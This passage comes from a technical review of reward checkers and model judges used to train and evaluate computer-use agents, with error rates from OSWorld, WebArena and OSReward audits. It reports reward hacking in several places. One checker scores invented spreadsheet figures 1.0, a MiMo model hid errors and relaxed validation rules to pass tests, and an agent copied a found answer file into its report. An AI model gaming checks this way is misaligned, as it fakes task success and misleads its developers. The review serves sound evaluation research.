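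AutoWebWorld describes a website as a finite-state machine, which is a list of possible states and the actions that lead from one to another. In a simple shop, the states could be "cart empty", "item in cart" and "order placed". A program can check from the current state whether the agent reached the goal. It can also confirm that the task is possible within the state machine by searching for a route to the goal, without running an agent. The difficulty is writing a list detailed enough to resemble a real site.

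Other projects recreate existing websites and add a validation program. WebAnything, described earlier, also starts from real sites. Others, like AutoGym, draw up a blueprint before they build anything.

Wang and colleagues object that GUI-Genesis, InfiniteWeb and AutoWebWorld all stay inside the browser. These systems can't produce a task like the expense report, in which the agent moves information from a PDF viewer to a desktop spreadsheet. CUA-Gym can also combine its mocks with desktop programs, and about 2,000 of its tasks do so.

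### What the pipelines take on trust

CUA-Gym requires a checker to give the right scores to two states, but an agent in training will produce thousands of others. The expense checker gives high scores to some bad states. It counts the entries but doesn't check their amounts. It accepts any formula with a multiplication sign as a recalculation and any formula with "ABS" as a discrepancy. It checks that six rows are yellow, but not that they are the right rows. An agent could invent all 50 amounts, colour six rows at random and still score 1.0 if the headings, totals and pie chart were in place.

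The same checker would penalise a better workbook. Suppose an agent copies everything correctly and marks the discrepancies with conditional formatting, a rule that colours a row automatically when its discrepancy exceeds a cent. A spreadsheet file stores such rules separately from each cell's own colour. The checker reads only the cell's own colour, so it would find no yellow rows and give the attempt 0.80. If both attempts were in the same training group, the one with invented figures would get the higher advantage.

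Wang and colleagues acknowledge that overly loose checks can survive their safeguards. Their trial runs could reveal one only if one of Claude's few attempts happened to trigger the fault and the judge noticed. An agent in training makes many more attempts, and reinforcement learning increases the frequency of any behaviour that earns an undeserved reward.

Damage is also hard to catch. Wang and colleagues tell the Discriminator to give points only for things that differ between the starting state and the golden state, so that an agent can't earn points by doing nothing. Information that the agent should leave alone is the same in both states, so preserving it earns no points. A checker can still return zero if that information has changed, but the Discriminator has to generate this test without being told to. The five conditions won't reveal that the test is missing, because neither state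 contains any damage.

The hidden context may also lead a checker to require details that the agent can't see. In one published task, the agent reads poll results in the imitation of Slack, makes a presentation about them and exports it as a PDF. The instruction doesn't name either file, but the checker returns zero unless it finds a presentation called feature_priority_q2.pptx on the desktop. It also takes off points if the title slide doesn't mention the second quarter of 2026, which the instruction doesn't ask for. The published script leaves out some of the Slack messages, so the missing details may be there. If they are only in the hidden context, a good presentation under any other name would score zero.

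The mocks depend on a similar chain of model decisions. The Web Agent tests a mock against the Plan Agent's specification, so if the specification describes how the real product works incorrectly, a mock with the same error will pass.

The mocks deliberately leave out some features of real products, including logins, delays and server faults, and they replace payments and sharing between accounts with fixed responses. An agent trained only on them never has to decide whether to press "Pay" again after a page freezes, and no reward in the set would penalise it for paying twice.

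## The case for combining program checks with model judges

Supporters of mixed rewards would divide a task into criteria and use a program or a model judge for each, depending on which is better suited to the evidence. In CUA-Gym's expense task, for example, a program can read the currency totals from the workbook, but a model judge can more easily tell from a picture whether the pie chart is readable.

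The argument for combining program checks with model judges is that they fail on different things. Checks can't assess how a page looks, and judges easily miss state that isn't on the screen. When Wei and colleagues compared both with human verdicts on the same checklists, the program checks agreed with people on 97.3% of items and the judge on 92.2%. The tasks came from a benchmark that had already excluded everything a program couldn't check, so this result isn't a reason to use checks everywhere.

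CUA-Gym and OpenComputer use judges before training to find faulty checkers. In a mixed reward, the judge's verdict affects the agent's score directly.

### Splitting the criteria of one task

Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks from OpenComputer's benchmark and used them only for analysis, so that other people could audit and reproduce every published score. In these tasks, they marked the criteria that no program could check as needing visual judgement by a model.

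Such a task might start with a Draw.io diagram of three boxes, "Draft", "Review" and "Archive", joined by arrows. The instruction is: "Insert a step called Approve between Review and Archive, with an arrow in and an arrow out. Don't rename or delete the other steps. Save the diagram and export it as flow.png, with every label readable." In the table, attempt A is correct, attempt B has an arrow that stops well short of "Archive", and attempt C deletes "Draft".

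| Criterion | Who decides, and from what | A | B | C |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| c1: there is one box called "Approve" | Check, from the saved diagram | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c2: the other three boxes are still there | Check, from the saved diagram | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c3: flow.png exists and opens as an image | Check, from the file | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c4: the arrows lead into and out of "Approve" | Judge, from a picture of the saved diagram | 1 | 0 | 1 |
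| c5: every label is readable | Judge, from flow.png | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward if every criterion is required** | c1 × c2 × c3 × c4 × c5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward with partial credit** | (c1 + c2 + c3 + c4 + c5) / 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A Draw.io file records which boxes an arrow is attached to. But an agent can draw a loose arrow that ends at the edge of a box, and a reader would see no difference. A program check could accept the attached arrows and leave only the loose ones to a model judge.

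If the judge overlooked the gap in attempt B, the reward would rise from 0 to 1 when every criterion is required, but only from 0.8 to 1.0 with partial credit. Partial credit therefore limits the harm from one wrong verdict, but it also gives a reward of 0.8 to an attempt that deletes somebody's work. The developer could avoid this by requiring c2 and averaging the other criteria. The reward would then be c2 × (c1 + c3 + c4 + c5) / 4, which gives attempt B 0.75 and attempt C 0.

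The choice of rule makes a large difference on real tasks. In OpenComputer, GPT-5.4 passed every check on 68.3% of tasks but earned 88.4% of the available credit. EvoCUA-8B, a small open model, passed every check on only 10.9% of tasks and earned 38.1% of the credit. If every check were required, on average at least 40% of EvoCUA-8B's groups of eight attempts would contain only failures, and the model would learn nothing from them.

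Splitting criteria this way requires one or more model calls per attempt, and someone must decide which criteria a program can check and which need a model judge. The overall reward is no longer deterministic, because the judge's scores for the same diagram can change between runs. The judge can still make visual mistakes, and a program check can still be wrong if someone assigns it a criterion it can't reliably measure.

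### Judges that act in the environment

A judge can also gather evidence missing from the agent's screenshots. *ProRe* (2025) describes a system that, after the agent attempts a task, sends evaluator agents into the software to carry out small inspection tasks. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, an evaluator agent could open the browser's cookie settings and check whether any remain.

VAGEN, the judge that Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, propose, investigates only as far as it needs to.

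1. It reads the last screenshot and a summary of what the agent did. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, because weak agents often make false claims in their reasoning. If the evidence is clear, VAGEN gives its verdict here.
2. If not, it asks for earlier screenshots that might settle the question.
3. If those don't help, it inspects the live machine by running shell commands, writing short Python programs, or clicking through the software.

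In the last step, the judge can write its own small checker for a single attempt.

Cui and colleagues ran VAGEN on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared its verdicts on OSWorld attempts with human ones. VAGEN agreed with people on 92.9% of attempts by a strong agent and 93.4% of attempts by a weak one. The best judges that only read the trajectory reached 84.7% and 86.7%, and ProRe reached 87.3% and 88.4%. Clicking through the software improved VAGEN's accuracy more than running code did. Measured against OSWorld's own scripts, its accuracy was 83.1% with both, 79.4% without clicking, and 82.0% without shell commands and Python.

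Each judge also served as the reward for training UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on about 6,000 generated tasks. The agent's score on the repaired OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN and to 30.5% with ProRe. So an acting judge can provide a useful reward when nobody has written a checker for the training tasks.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested acting judges on 516 labelled attempts at tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted attempts that succeeded) and recall (the share of successes that the judge accepted). Giving a judge tools and access to the environment raised its F1 by about 0.13 on average:

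| Attempts judged | GPT-5-mini, reading only | With tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, reading only | With tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Presentations | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Word-processor documents | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Spreadsheets | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Databases | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Average over all seven categories | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The gains are largest in office software, but there are only 104 office attempts, 24 of them with documents. An F1 of 0.72 is also only slightly better than the 0.67 that a judge would score by accepting everything if half the attempts were successes. Shi and colleagues say their acting judges consistently beat the best reading judges, but Gemini 3 Pro, which only read, averaged 0.75, above GPT-5-mini with tools and slightly below DeepSeek with tools.

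Access to the environment doesn't help much if the judge looks in the wrong place. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different team from CUA-Gym's, had one model decide what to inspect and when to stop, while another, the probe, operated the software. For a task that required notes on every slide, GPT-5.4 asked the probe for a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict, although one slide without notes would have been enough to establish failure. Models ranging from one with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 all agreed with the benchmarks' checkers about 68–70% of the time, averaged over desktop, phone and web tasks.

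Training the model helped more than using a larger one. Wang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on OSWorld attempts, rewarding it for matching the checkers' verdicts and avoiding unnecessary probing. Its average agreement rose from 69.6% to 74.1%, with gains on phone and web tasks it hadn't trained on. On OSWorld itself it only tied with GPT-5.4, at about 82%, though it probed much less. Its agreement on the web tasks was just 62.8%, which is poor for a reward.

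An agent trained with VeriCUA's verdicts solved 17 of 74 held-out multi-application tasks at least once in four tries, up from 13 before training. With verdicts from the untrained version of the judge, the agent solved 15. These differences are too small to show that the better judge produced a better agent.

An acting judge uses a lot of compute and machine time. VAGEN took 17.4 steps on average to judge attempts by an agent that averaged 28.5 steps, and the agent's virtual machine had to stay open while it did so. An acting judge may also need a strong model. In the VeriCUA comparison, VAGEN running on a 4-billion-parameter model agreed with OSWorld's checkers 65.3% of the time, while a reading judge that took a majority vote over four runs on the same model agreed 71.5% of the time.

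The reward is even less repeatable than a reading judge's, because inspecting the software can change its state. Closing a dialog box or reopening a document may destroy the evidence. Replaying the agent's actions doesn't reliably recreate the end state either, so Wang and colleagues gave the judge only one training attempt per state. Because they couldn't compare several attempts at the same problem, as GRPO does, they compared rewards across different end states. Cui and colleagues found that a judge restricted to read-only operations could inspect one machine several times, and that a majority vote over those inspections was more accurate. Voting makes the verdict more stable, but it doesn't help if the judge looks for the wrong evidence every time.

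### Rubrics for an environment whose contents are known

A model judge has less to work out when the developer controls the environment and knows what is in it. *Fara-1.5* describes six imitation websites, including an email program, a calendar and a marketplace. For tasks that change something, a program compares the site's database before and after the attempt and lists every row that differs. A language model then decides whether those changes are exactly what the instruction asked for. For tasks that only look something up, the pipeline stores the right answer when it creates the task and compares the agent's answer with it.

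Suppose the task is to reply to one email, and the agent replies but also deletes a calendar invitation. The comparison would list both changes, even if nobody had written a check for deleted invitations. Because the program supplies the complete list, the judge only has to recognise that the user didn't ask for the deletion, rather than find it in a long series of screenshots.

A database doesn't show everything that matters. An agent that books the right flight without asking for permission could leave the same records as one that asks first. Fara-1.5 therefore has separate verifiers for task correctness, efficiency, and behaviour at "critical points", where the agent is about to do something irreversible. An attempt enters the training data only if it passes all three. On live websites, whose databases aren't accessible, an attempt passes the correctness check if the Universal Verifier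 gives it a process score of at least 0.8, which can happen even if the attempt doesn't complete the task.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of general-purpose models, describes combining program checks with a model judge in reinforcement learning. Model-run agents build simulated workplaces from files, databases and imitations of office software, then explore them and write tasks. Each task has a list of yes-or-no items. Code checks items such as database values and file formats, and a language model judges items about open-ended content. If the task is to prepare an invoice, for example, code could check the amount and the model could judge whether the covering letter explains a discount.

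Xiaomi tests the lists before training. If a judge model gives different answers to the same item on repeated runs, or different models disagree, the item may be ambiguous. A reviewing agent also studies attempts by stronger and weaker models, then revises items that reject valid work or accept incomplete work. Some items check for unwanted changes to other files. The pipeline also constructs false solutions to test whether they pass.

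Building the environments takes much of the effort. Fara-1.5's websites needed recordings of people using the real products, then about three to five rounds of human review each. For the larger MiMo model, grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost of a $2.6 million reinforcement learning run, or about $330,000, though that figure covers all tasks, most of which were coding tasks.

The database comparison is deterministic, but the model's interpretation of it can vary. Xiaomi uses one fixed version of its own model as the grader during training, which keeps the standard consistent but doesn't make it correct. The remaining errors come from misunderstanding the task. If the model that writes the rubric misreads the instruction, the code and the judge will both check for the wrong requirement.

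### The weakest required part

Critics can object that a mixed reward is only as sound as its weakest required part. In the diagram task, an agent that draws a bad arrow can pass all three exact checks and still earn full reward if the judge accepts the arrow. This problem can become more serious during training, because once the agent reliably passes the checks, only the judged criteria distinguish its attempts. Suppose all eight attempts in a group pass every check but have a bad arrow, and the judge wrongly accepts one. This mistake gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven an advantage of −0.38.

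Requiring every criterion to be met also causes more good attempts to fail. Suppose each of the three checks accepted correct work 98% of the time, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time on each of the two judged items. If the errors were independent, only 76% of perfect diagrams would earn the reward.

Supporters reply that the alternatives are worse. If the developer leaves the arrows out of the reward, every bad arrow passes. If a judge scores the whole task, it can also make mistakes about the saved file. The developer could drop the task, as Wei and colleagues did, but then the agent gets no practice with arrows, which is a small loss for a benchmark but a much larger one for someone training an agent to design slides.

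A developer can also limit the judge's influence on the reward. For some coding tasks, Xiaomi multiplies the test result by two judged scores, one for the quality of the solution and one for how the agent worked: R = R_test × S_sol × S_beh. An attempt that fails the tests gets zero regardless of its judged scores.

For its other coding tasks, Xiaomi mainly uses the judge to rank the attempts that passed. Suppose four of eight attempts pass, giving each passing attempt an advantage of +0.5 and each failed one −0.5 (Xiaomi doesn't divide by the standard deviation here). If the judge gives two of the passing attempts a quality factor of 1 and the other two a factor of 0.5, their advantages become +0.67 and +0.33 respectively. The passing attempts' advantages still add up to 2, and the failed attempts stay at −0.5. A wrong ranking therefore changes how strongly the model learns from a passing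 attempt, but doesn't turn a failed one into a success. The judge can also cancel the reward of an attempt that copied a leaked solution.

In a coding-only comparison, the smaller MiMo model improved for longer with this ranking than without it. Without the ranking, its attempts grew longer until many reached the length limit, and Xiaomi's audits found the model increasingly hiding errors and relaxing validation rules to pass the tests. This is good evidence that a judge can correct some habits that an incomplete program check encourages. But the method depends on having tests that can reject failed work without the judge, and no such test exists for the arrows in the diagram.

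## How often program checks are wrong

Researchers often evaluate a model judge by how closely it matches a benchmark's checkers, which assumes that the checkers are right. Cui and colleagues found that on OSWorld attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges that read only the trajectory disagreed with the checkers about a quarter of the time. The same judges agreed more closely with people than with the checkers, so the checkers were probably wrong in at least some of those disagreements.

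A checker can reject correct work or accept failed work, so measuring its accuracy takes two numbers. Success recall is the share of successful attempts that it accepts, and fail recall is the share of failed attempts that it rejects. A checker can do well on one and badly on the other, and a single figure for its agreement with human judgments doesn't show this difference.

### What the repair of OSWorld turned up

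The July 2025 repair of OSWorld, which produced OSWorld-Verified, is a good public record of checker errors. OSWorld had gone through four rounds of checks before release, but XLANG Lab still received roughly 300 reports of problems from AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. About ten people spent two months on the repair. They mostly changed the checkers rather than the instructions, so that old and new scores would stay comparable.

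Many of the repairs stop checkers from rejecting correct work in a form the task's author hadn't foreseen. Spreadsheet checkers now ignore harmless differences such as a dollar sign in a currency column, and colour checks accept a range of shades. PDF checks compare pages by perceptual hashing, which gives similar codes to images that look alike, so a slight shift in layout no longer counts as a failure. The lab also installed missing fonts, because their absence could change the formatting of documents and slides.

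Other checkers accept work that is wrong. Epoch AI, which reviewed the benchmark after the repair, describes a task in which a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user wants to "zoom out a little bit". The checker tests only whether the zoom level has fallen, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes.

Sometimes the instruction is at fault. "Fill all blank cells" could refer to a whole sheet or only part of it, and Epoch AI's reviewers could not find a list matching one task's "IMDB Top 30". About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible by design, so an agent that declared every task impossible would score about 8%. Other tasks are unintentionally impossible. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* describes a task about the battery percentage that no agent could complete because the virtual machine has no battery data.

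Checkers also become outdated as websites change. XLANG Lab rewrote several checks to use a page's address instead of its HTML structure, extended booking windows from four months to eight or more, and replaced the ticket site SeatGeek with Ticketek because SeatGeek blocked agents. Epoch AI still found a TripAdvisor task whose checker relies on elements being at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task unsolvable.

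OSWorld's checks of the end state can't detect damage an agent does along the way, and XLANG Lab's list of repairs doesn't mention this problem. The checks also can't enforce a rule about method if following it leaves no trace in the end state. These errors produce undeserved successes, so developers who investigate an unexpected zero are unlikely to find them.

The same bias probably affects all 300 reports. Developers have a reason to complain when their agent gets a zero for good work, but not when it gets an undeserved point. XLANG Lab says that most people who found problems had no motivation to report them, and that some changed the tasks in their own copies. Several reports may also concern the same task. The reports therefore show what kinds of errors occur, but can't be used to estimate how often checks are wrong.

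### Epoch AI's review of every task

Epoch AI made its estimate more systematically. One reviewer inspected all 361 tasks that don't need Google Drive, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. Based on how often the two agreed, Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of tasks have errors serious enough to invalidate them, a rate it considers normal for an AI benchmark.

The zoom check is too loose, but other checkers can reject correct work. In a car rental task, the user asks for cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the checker also requires noon as the time on both days. Another checker compares the agent's answer with a median price of 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27, so it always rejects the correct answer.

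The reviewers sometimes disagreed about what counted as an error. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides. One reviewer thought it was fatally unclear whether this meant moving the box or aligning the text inside it, while the other thought the agent could reasonably guess the intended meaning. Epoch AI argues that ambiguity can affect at most 28% of tasks because people completed 72% in the original study. This doesn't follow, since people may have guessed the intended meaning of many ambiguous instructions.

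About 10% of the benchmark's instructions have also changed since the July 2025 repair, and about 10% of its tasks depend on live web data. The same agent can therefore score differently on different dates.

The share of tasks with faulty checkers is different from the share of attempts that are scored wrongly. The zoom checker is faulty but gives the right score to every agent that zooms out sensibly, while the checker with the wrong median price misjudges every correct attempt. Measuring how often checkers give the wrong reward therefore requires examining what agents did.

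### Second looks at rejected attempts

Three groups have compared checkers' verdicts with human ones on real attempts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* covers 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models labelled all of them, and two groups of people labelled 104, including every case on which the models disagreed. In the final labels, 16 of the 150 attempts had succeeded, and another 7 had failed because the task was broken. In one WebArena task, for example, the checker rejected a correct list of book recommendations.

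Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 in four configurations on 165 tasks from WebArena and had people review the failures. The reviewers changed a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements. In each configuration, they found 9 to 14 successes that the checker had marked as failures, which raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The checker was typically wrong because it required a strict answer format or missed a correct change to a website.

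Cui and colleagues had people label attempts at OSWorld-Verified tasks by a strong agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a weak one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Their published precision and recall figures imply that people judged about 237 of Claude's 361 attempts successful, while the checkers passed 202. For UI-TARS, people judged roughly 105 attempts successful and the checkers passed roughly 81.

| Attempts | Rejected by the checker | Successful according to the review |
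|---|---:|---:|
| OSWorld-Verified, three agents (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score*) | 57 | 8 (14%) |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 (22%) |
| VisualWebArena, which adds tasks involving images | 23 | 3 (13%) |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 |
| AssistantBench, on the open web | 23 | 0, but 5 broken tasks |
| WebArena-Lite, four configurations (Gan) | 468 | 47 (10%) |
| OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Cui) | 159 | about 35 (22%) |
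| OSWorld-Verified, UI-TARS-1.5-7B (Cui) | 280 | about 25 (9%) |

The last two rows are net differences, so they would be too low if the checkers had also accepted failed attempts. The WorkArena result is encouraging because its checkers read exact database records, but it covers only 24 attempts, so the true rate could still be above 10%.

The last two rows also show why a checker can look worse as agents improve. A stronger agent gives it more successes to reject by mistake and fewer real failures to reject correctly, so a larger share of its rejections are wrong. Yet the checkers wrongly rejected a smaller share of the stronger agent's successes, about 15% for Claude compared with more than a fifth for the weaker agent. In Gan's four configurations, they wrongly rejected between 15.5% and 24.6% of successes, so success recall was about 75 to 85%, or lower if some of the accepted attempts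 were really failures.

Such errors can change the result of an experiment. In one of Gan and colleagues' comparisons, the checkers credited GPT-5.5 with 49 tasks when it had 15 steps and only 43 when it had 25, which suggested that the extra steps hurt its performance. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57.

These rates can't apply to the best current agents on OSWorld-Verified. The top system scored 90.2% in August 2026, so the checkers rejected fewer than 10% of its attempts, rightly or wrongly. Later repairs may partly explain this. Agents may also have become better at guessing which of several reasonable results a checker expects.

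Reviewers also disagree about which attempts deserve to pass. On the 104 attempts that all of them labelled in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score*, one model judged 7.7% of the failure verdicts wrong, while one human group judged 20.2% wrong.

### Wrong work made on purpose

Reviewing only rejected attempts can reveal false rejections but not false acceptances. Checking accepted attempts too would help, but ordinary attempts may seldom expose a loose checker, since few agents would do something like zoom a spreadsheet out to 10%. An auditor can test fail recall (the share of failed attempts that the checker rejects) more directly by creating plausible wrong results and running the checker on them.

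Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, audited the checkers of 82 public tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work. All 82 tasks can run without a display. A model read each checker's code and reported possible faults, and a second model tried to refute each report. This left 158 of the 723 reported faults. Of these, 91 made the checker too lenient and 29 too strict. Most of the rest concerned missing checks or crashes.

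The researchers then built examples for 70 findings and ran the real checkers on them. They confirmed 36 findings and refuted 2. Nearly all the others were inconclusive because the benchmark's own reference solution didn't get full marks on the researchers' machines. The confirmed findings affect 27 of the 82 tasks. One checker compares only five totals from a set of transactions, so it gives full marks even if every transaction belongs to "unknown customer". Another looks for certain patterns in the code of a medical survival analysis and accepts an analysis whose survival times are random numbers.

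Most of the faults here are cases of leniency, whereas every confirmed checker error in the reviews of rejected attempts was a case of strictness. Much of this contrast comes from the methods, since reviewing only rejected attempts can reveal only overly strict checks, and a model searching code for loopholes will tend to find lenient ones. The 27 faulty tasks don't mean that a third of attempts get the wrong score. Zhang and colleagues have some interest in finding faults in existing checkers because they are promoting a system that generates checkers, but they confirmed these faults by running the code.

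Ready-made tests can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues removed one piece at a time from each reference solution in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark with hand-written checks. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still got full marks.

### Scale's corrupted documents

In *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI, which sells training data for computer-use agents, tested checkers for office work in finance, law and engineering. Coding models wrote 603 checkers, all of which gave the reference answer a score of 1.0. For 38 tasks, the team then changed only the most important number in the finished document.

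None of the 38 corrupted documents failed. Twenty-five got a perfect score. In the other 13 cases, the checker detected the wrong number, but that check was one of many in a weighted average, so the total score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

CUA-Gym's tests on the golden and starting states would not catch this fault either, because a document with one wrong number is almost identical to the golden state and very different from the starting one. The small deductions are less harmful in training than they look, since a correct document would still rank above an otherwise similar corrupted one in the same group. But a corrupted document with better formatting could easily score higher than a correct one.

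The Scale team also turned items from human-written rubrics into program checks and compared the results with a model judge's. The checks passed 99.5% of the items that the judge passed. That figure leaves out the items the judge failed, so it doesn't measure how often the checks accept work that the judge rejects.

The team's criticism of OSWorld 2.0 is harder to assess. In one task with dozens of steps, a single comparison with a reference file determines the whole score, and a leading model got 0 where two weaker ones got 1. This may be a scoring error, or the weaker models may have done the task correctly. In another task, an agent that schedules a meeting slightly earlier or later than requested gets 0, the same as an agent that does nothing. Whether this is too strict depends on how exact the requested time was.

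Scale recommends testing a checker before use by deliberately corrupting important values. It also recommends giving no reward unless the central facts are correct, with partial credit only for the rest. Where possible, a checker should recompute results from the submitted work instead of comparing it with a reference file. In one case, an agent found the file with the expected answers and copied them into its report, which passed. If a judge scores part of the task, it needs all the relevant material. Scale's judge gave a correct financial memo 0.5 when the judge's software left out the charts, and 0.98 once a vision model processed them.

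The corruption test is sound and easy for others to repeat, but Shi and colleagues at Scale tested checkers from their own pipeline on their own tasks. They also recommend Scale's own approach, which combines checks, judges and expert review. The result is strong evidence that a generated checker's accepting the reference answer proves little about its reliability, but it doesn't give an error rate for hand-written checkers.

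### OpenComputer's comparison with people

OpenComputer has the strongest result in favour of checkers. Wei and colleagues had people decide whether completed attempts at 120 tasks had succeeded, then scored the same attempts with the project's checkers and with a model judge, using the same checklists for both. The checkers agreed with the human verdict on 113 attempts (94%), and the judge agreed on 95 (79%).

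The judge read the agent's actions, picked out the steps likely to contain evidence, and could request more screenshots. It still missed small differences on crowded screens and evidence that had scrolled out of view in a terminal, which the checkers could read directly.

But these checkers, written by a coding agent, had already been through the trial runs and repairs described earlier. In 159 of 450 such runs on simple tasks, the checker and the model that examined the attempt disagreed on at least one criterion. The project attributed 76 of these cases to the checker and repaired 68 of them within three rounds of revision.

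The checkers matched the human labels on 85.2% of the 120 attempts before these repairs and 94.1% after them. The original checkers were right on about 102 attempts, only seven more than the judge. Repairs guided by a model's verdicts account for about 11 of the 18 attempts in the checkers' final lead over the judge. The experiment supports using a program for the final score, but it shows that a model's criticism can greatly improve that program.

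The repair procedure detects an error only when the checker and the model disagree, and it counts the checker as repaired once their verdicts match. If both overlook the same missing requirement, the error goes undetected. If the model is wrong, a repair could copy its mistake into the checker. The rise in agreement with people suggests that good repairs far outnumbered bad ones, at least on these tasks.

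Wei and colleagues also tested their own checkers, on tasks already chosen to suit program checks. They found seven mismatches in 120 attempts, which is compatible with a true error rate of about 3% to 12%. They don't report how many of the seven were false successes rather than false rejections, so the result gives neither success recall nor fail recall.

### What would settle the dispute

An independent audit could largely settle how often checkers are wrong. People who did not build the checkers would label random samples of accepted and rejected attempts without seeing the checker's verdict. If the true error rate were about 6%, about 240 attempts from each group would be enough to estimate it to within three percentage points. The auditors would report false successes and false rejections separately, and add deliberately corrupted results to test for errors that ordinary attempts rarely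 trigger.

The auditors would need the saved files and the running software as well as the trajectory. Even screenshots make a large difference. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score*, one model identified 14 false rejections with screenshots and 8 without them, while the other identified 10 with them and 6 without.

Human labels need checking too. Rosset and colleagues applied their own guidelines to 30 attempts that another project's annotators had labelled successful, and judged 8 of them to be failures. *OSReward* (2026), a collection of labelled attempts for testing reward models, re-examined 373 candidates for its hardest subset and corrected 18 wrong labels. At least two people should therefore label each attempt, following written rules for cases such as an unrequested change that does no harm.

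The audit should also include attempts by agents trained on the checkers, since these agents may have learned to exploit loose checks that other agents rarely encounter.

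## How often model judges are wrong, and in which direction

OpenComputer's judge agreed with people on 95 of 120 attempts, but this result covers one judge on tasks chosen to suit program checks. A broader test needs clear instructions and labels that don't come from checkers, because checkers also make mistakes.

*OSReward* therefore collected new attempts at new tasks and had people label them. Its test set, released in July 2026, contains 1,019 attempts on websites, Windows, Ubuntu Linux and Android. The paper uses it to test 27 models as judges.

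### Where the labels came from

Annotators explored the software and wrote about 1,500 instructions. Other annotators threw out the ambiguous and unanswerable ones, which left about 800. Agents running on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted these tasks. The team discarded attempts ruined by a blocked website or a crash, which left 1,128.

Three people independently labelled each attempt after reviewing all its screenshots, actions and reasoning. All three agreed on 75% of the attempts. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the other 282 and agreed on a verdict. The team then dropped 109 attempts with quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures. The labelling took about 800 hours, or roughly 47 minutes for each attempt in the final set.

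An attempt counts as a failure if the agent gives a correct answer that it didn't find or confirm in the software, which is a stricter rule than usual. For example, an agent that opens a museum's website but gives the opening hours from memory fails even if the hours are right. The judges received the same rule.

People also make mistakes when judging these attempts. In the first round, two annotators agreed 83.3% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and equally common, each annotator would have been right about 91% of the time. A judge with 90% accuracy would therefore be roughly as reliable as a single annotator.

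### What the 27 judges got wrong

Each judge received the instruction, the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning, and the last five screenshots. It returned "success" or "fail" and could not use tools or inspect the software. The table shows seven of the judges and, for comparison, an imaginary one that always answers "fail".

| Judge | Accuracy, all 1,019 | Success recall | Fail recall | Accuracy, 284 hard cases | Success recall | Fail recall |
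|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 96.6% | 79.8% | 57.0% | 86.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
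| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0% | 99.1% | 54.9% | 31.4% | 97.7% | 2.5% |
| Always "fail" | 56.8% | 0% | 100% | 69.7% | 0% | 100% |

The team treats about 90% accuracy as the usual minimum for a training reward, and only the strongest judges come close to that. Claude Opus 4.8 dates from May 2026, so newer models may do better.

The 284 hard cases are mostly attempts on which the three annotators disagreed, and the team deliberately included more failures (about 70%) than successes. Claude Opus 4.8, the best judge, got 198 right (69.7%), the same number as a judge that always answers "fail". This doesn't estimate how well it would do on ordinary attempts, since the team picked these for their difficulty.

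Across all the judges, false acceptances were three times as common as false rejections. For the strongest judges, they were about twice as common. The set contains 1.3 failures for every success, which explains only a small part of the imbalance. In two-thirds of all errors, the agent stopped short of the goal and the judge accepted the attempt anyway. The team describes this as the leading error of every judge, but that can't be true of GPT-5.2, whose rates imply about 119 false rejections and 45 false acceptances.

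At the rates in the table, if an agent succeeded in 100 of 1,000 attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 would accept about 91 of the successes and about 100 of the 900 failures. Qwen3-VL-235B would accept 99 of the successes and about 406 of the failures.

Judges are weaker still at grading how an agent succeeded. For the 440 successes, people also rated whether the agent had stayed within the task and whether it had wasted steps. GPT-5.5 was the best judge of these two qualities, averaging 63.5 on a scale where giving every attempt the same rating earns 50. Judges tended to give top marks for staying within the task regardless of what the agent had done, which is a problem for a mixed reward that relies on a judge to notice side effects.

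### Older judges and their numbers

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, April 2025), the most cited warning about model judges, tested 12 of them on 1,302 web attempts that experts had labelled. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, so at least 30% of the attempts that each judge accepted were failures.

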